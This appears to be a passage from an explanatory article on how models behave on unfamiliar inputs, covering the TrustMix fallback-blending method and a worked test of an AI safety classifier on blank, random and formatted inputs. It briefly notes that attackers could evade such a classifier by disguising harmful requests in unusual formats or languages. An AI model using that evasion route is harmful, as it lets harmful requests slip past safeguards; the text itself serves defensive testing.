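Training on empty inputs can also hide a shortcut without removing it. If the developer of the owl detector adds black frames labelled "no bird", the detector could learn to recognise completely uniform pictures and still give darkness the same weight in all others. It would then classify the black frame that had revealed the problem correctly, but would still give a gull at night a 0.92 probability of being an owl.

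### Blending in a chosen fallback

TrustMix changes the default without retraining the model. Ziomek and colleagues calculate the weight T on the model's own prediction as

T = 1 / (1 + e^g(D))

where D measures how far the input is from the training data and g is a small network that can never decrease as D grows. Its construction guarantees that T approaches zero for extremely distant inputs, which leaves only the chosen fallback.

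For D, they use the Mahalanobis distance:

D = (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)

Here φ holds the input's features, μ is their average in training, and Σ is their covariance matrix. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 1, and an input differs from their averages by 4 and 3, then D = 16/4 + 9/1 = 13. The second feature adds more to D because it varied less in training.

Ziomek and colleagues fit g on familiar examples that the model did not train on. Some of these lie further from the average than others, so they give some information about how errors grow with distance. Removing the most distant examples usually harmed predictions on unfamiliar data more than removing the same number at random. When no better fallback is available, TrustMix uses the mean and spread of the model's predictions on its training data, which resembles the optimal constant solution. For classifiers, it blends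 the scores, then reduces them according to their uncertainty before applying softmax.

The table compares TrustMix with the unadjusted model on corrupted pictures. It uses Gaussian negative log-likelihood for age predictions and calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) for the classifiers. Lower is better for both.

| Task | Unadjusted model | TrustMix |
|---|---|---|
| Age from a face | 8.36 | 1.57 |
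| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.288 | 0.192 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.040 | 0.069 |

The largest gain was on faces, where Kang and colleagues had found that noisy pixels move a network away from its constant answer. The distance accounts for most of this gain, since a simpler method that uses the same distance only to widen the predicted spread reduced the loss from 8.36 to 2.12. The fallback still mattered, because the simpler method's 95% intervals were about seven times as wide as TrustMix's.

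The classification results are weaker. According to the paper, TrustMix had the lowest calibration error on corrupted pictures, or statistically tied for it, in every setting. The paper's own figures for ResNet-152 contradict this, since the unadjusted model did better. On ImageNet, the fallback alone never did better than the model, even on the most distant pictures.

TrustMix can work only if the distance predicts errors. The rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 if larger distances always come with larger errors, was 0.49 for faces and 0.39 for ImageNet, but only 0.08 for predictions of a ship's engine power. Replacing the Mahalanobis distance with one based on the classifier's scores made little difference for the vision transformer but raised ResNet-152's calibration error from 0.069 to 0.103.

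The Mahalanobis distance failed when Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the distance separated dogs from the known classes with an area under the curve of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Black pictures may cause a similar problem, since Müller and Hein found that this distance is often in the normal range for inputs with short feature vectors.

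Suppose the owl detector's fallback score is 0 and TrustMix only blends scores. If the black frame is rated as far from the training images and T is 0.2, its score falls from 2.5 to 0.5 and the probability of "owl" falls from 0.92 to 0.62. But all the owls in training were photographed at night, so a black frame may be rated as fairly close to them. If T is 0.9, the probability is still 0.90.

### A test for a safety classifier

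An operator can use the same reasoning to test a safety classifier. The operator should first collect several kinds of no-signal input, with many different examples of each, and send them through the same chat template as real prompts. The operator should record the harm probabilities as well as the labels.

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 was trained on 10,000 equally weighted prompts, 20% of them harmful. The operator tests it on 100 inputs of each kind.

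| Input | Average harm probability | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces and line breaks | 0.21 | 100 |
| Random English words | 0.19 | 98 |
| Random letters | 0.24 | 96 |
| Numbered list without text | 0.71 | 9 |

Of the 400 outputs, 303 (76%) are "harmless". That share depends on how many inputs of each kind the operator chose, so the separate rows are more informative. The first three kinds average close to 0.20, the constant answer for this training set, which is consistent with a fallback. For a finetuned language model, the operator should also check the label frequencies among unfamiliar training examples, if the training data are available.

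A fallback does not explain the detector's output on the numbered lists. To test whether numbering also affects its output on real prompts, the operator adds numbering to 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts without changing the words.

| Prompts | Flagged without numbering | Flagged with numbering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3% | 22% |
| Harmful | 88% | 96% |

Numbering raises the share of prompts flagged in both classes, so the lists without text revealed a cue that causes errors on real prompts. With 100 prompts, the true rate behind the 22% could be from about 15% to 31%. The operator should repeat the test with another change of format, such as a heading, to check whether the classifier reacts the same way to any change of format. Length, language and alarming words each need their own test, with everything else held constant.

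The cue may come from the training data. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 numbered prompts in training were harmful. The developer can remove the numbering from 700 of these and add it to 700 harmless prompts. Then 20% of numbered prompts are harmful, the same as for other prompts, and the overall label frequencies don't change. If the association between numbering and harm caused the default, retraining on the changed data should lower the average for lists without text from 0.71 to about 0.20. If the average stays near 0.71, the cue probably has another source, such as the language model's earlier training. The developer should also retrain on the original data with a different random starting point, to measure how much the default varies by chance.

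Some kinds of no-signal input should be kept out of any retraining and saved for testing. A classifier that trains on blank messages and passes a test on blank messages may still fail on random letters. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies a similar rule in its benchmark, requiring training and test outliers to come from different groups. Content-free calibration carries the same risk, because it measures the bias on one kind of input and corrects all the others by that amount.

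### Block, pass or refer to a person

Once the operator can change the default output, someone has to choose it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how developers of safety-critical systems plan their responses to alerts as part of deployment. The plan covers the immediate action, an assessment of the alert's impact and the steps to correct the problem.

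For a safety classifier, the best default depends on how often unfamiliar prompts are harmful and on how bad each error is. Suppose that passing a harmful prompt carries a loss of 1,000, blocking a harmless one a loss of 5, and having a person check a prompt a loss of 2. These numbers are again invented. Suppose also that the person always decides correctly. If a share p of the unfamiliar prompts is harmful, the average loss per prompt is 1,000p for passing them all, 5(1 − p) for blocking them all, and 2 for having a person check them all.

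| Share harmful | Pass | Block | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.00 | 2 |
| 5% | 50 | 4.75 | 2 |
| 80% | 800 | 1.00 | 2 |

Passing has the lowest expected loss below 0.2%, referring to reviewers between 0.2% and 60%, and blocking above 60%. Without reviewers, blocking has a lower expected loss than passing above about 0.5%. These percentages are shares of unfamiliar prompts, which may differ greatly from the share among all prompts.

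If 10,000 unfamiliar prompts arrive each day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewers need about 333 hours a day. They may also have to read private messages, and users have to wait for an answer. An operator can send the prompts to a larger language model first, as Kramár and colleagues did with uncertain cases, but that model may have the same weaknesses as the classifier.

A single default for everything unfamiliar is rarely the best choice. Software can recognise a blank message before the classifier runs and ask the user to write something, much as a speech detector removes silence before Whisper transcribes a recording. Blocking all unfamiliar text would most affect people who write in languages with little training data. Allowing all of it would let attackers easily evade the classifier by disguising harmful requests in an unusual format or language. The share of harmful prompts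 in that format would then rise, and the default that was least harmful when the operator chose it could become the worst option.
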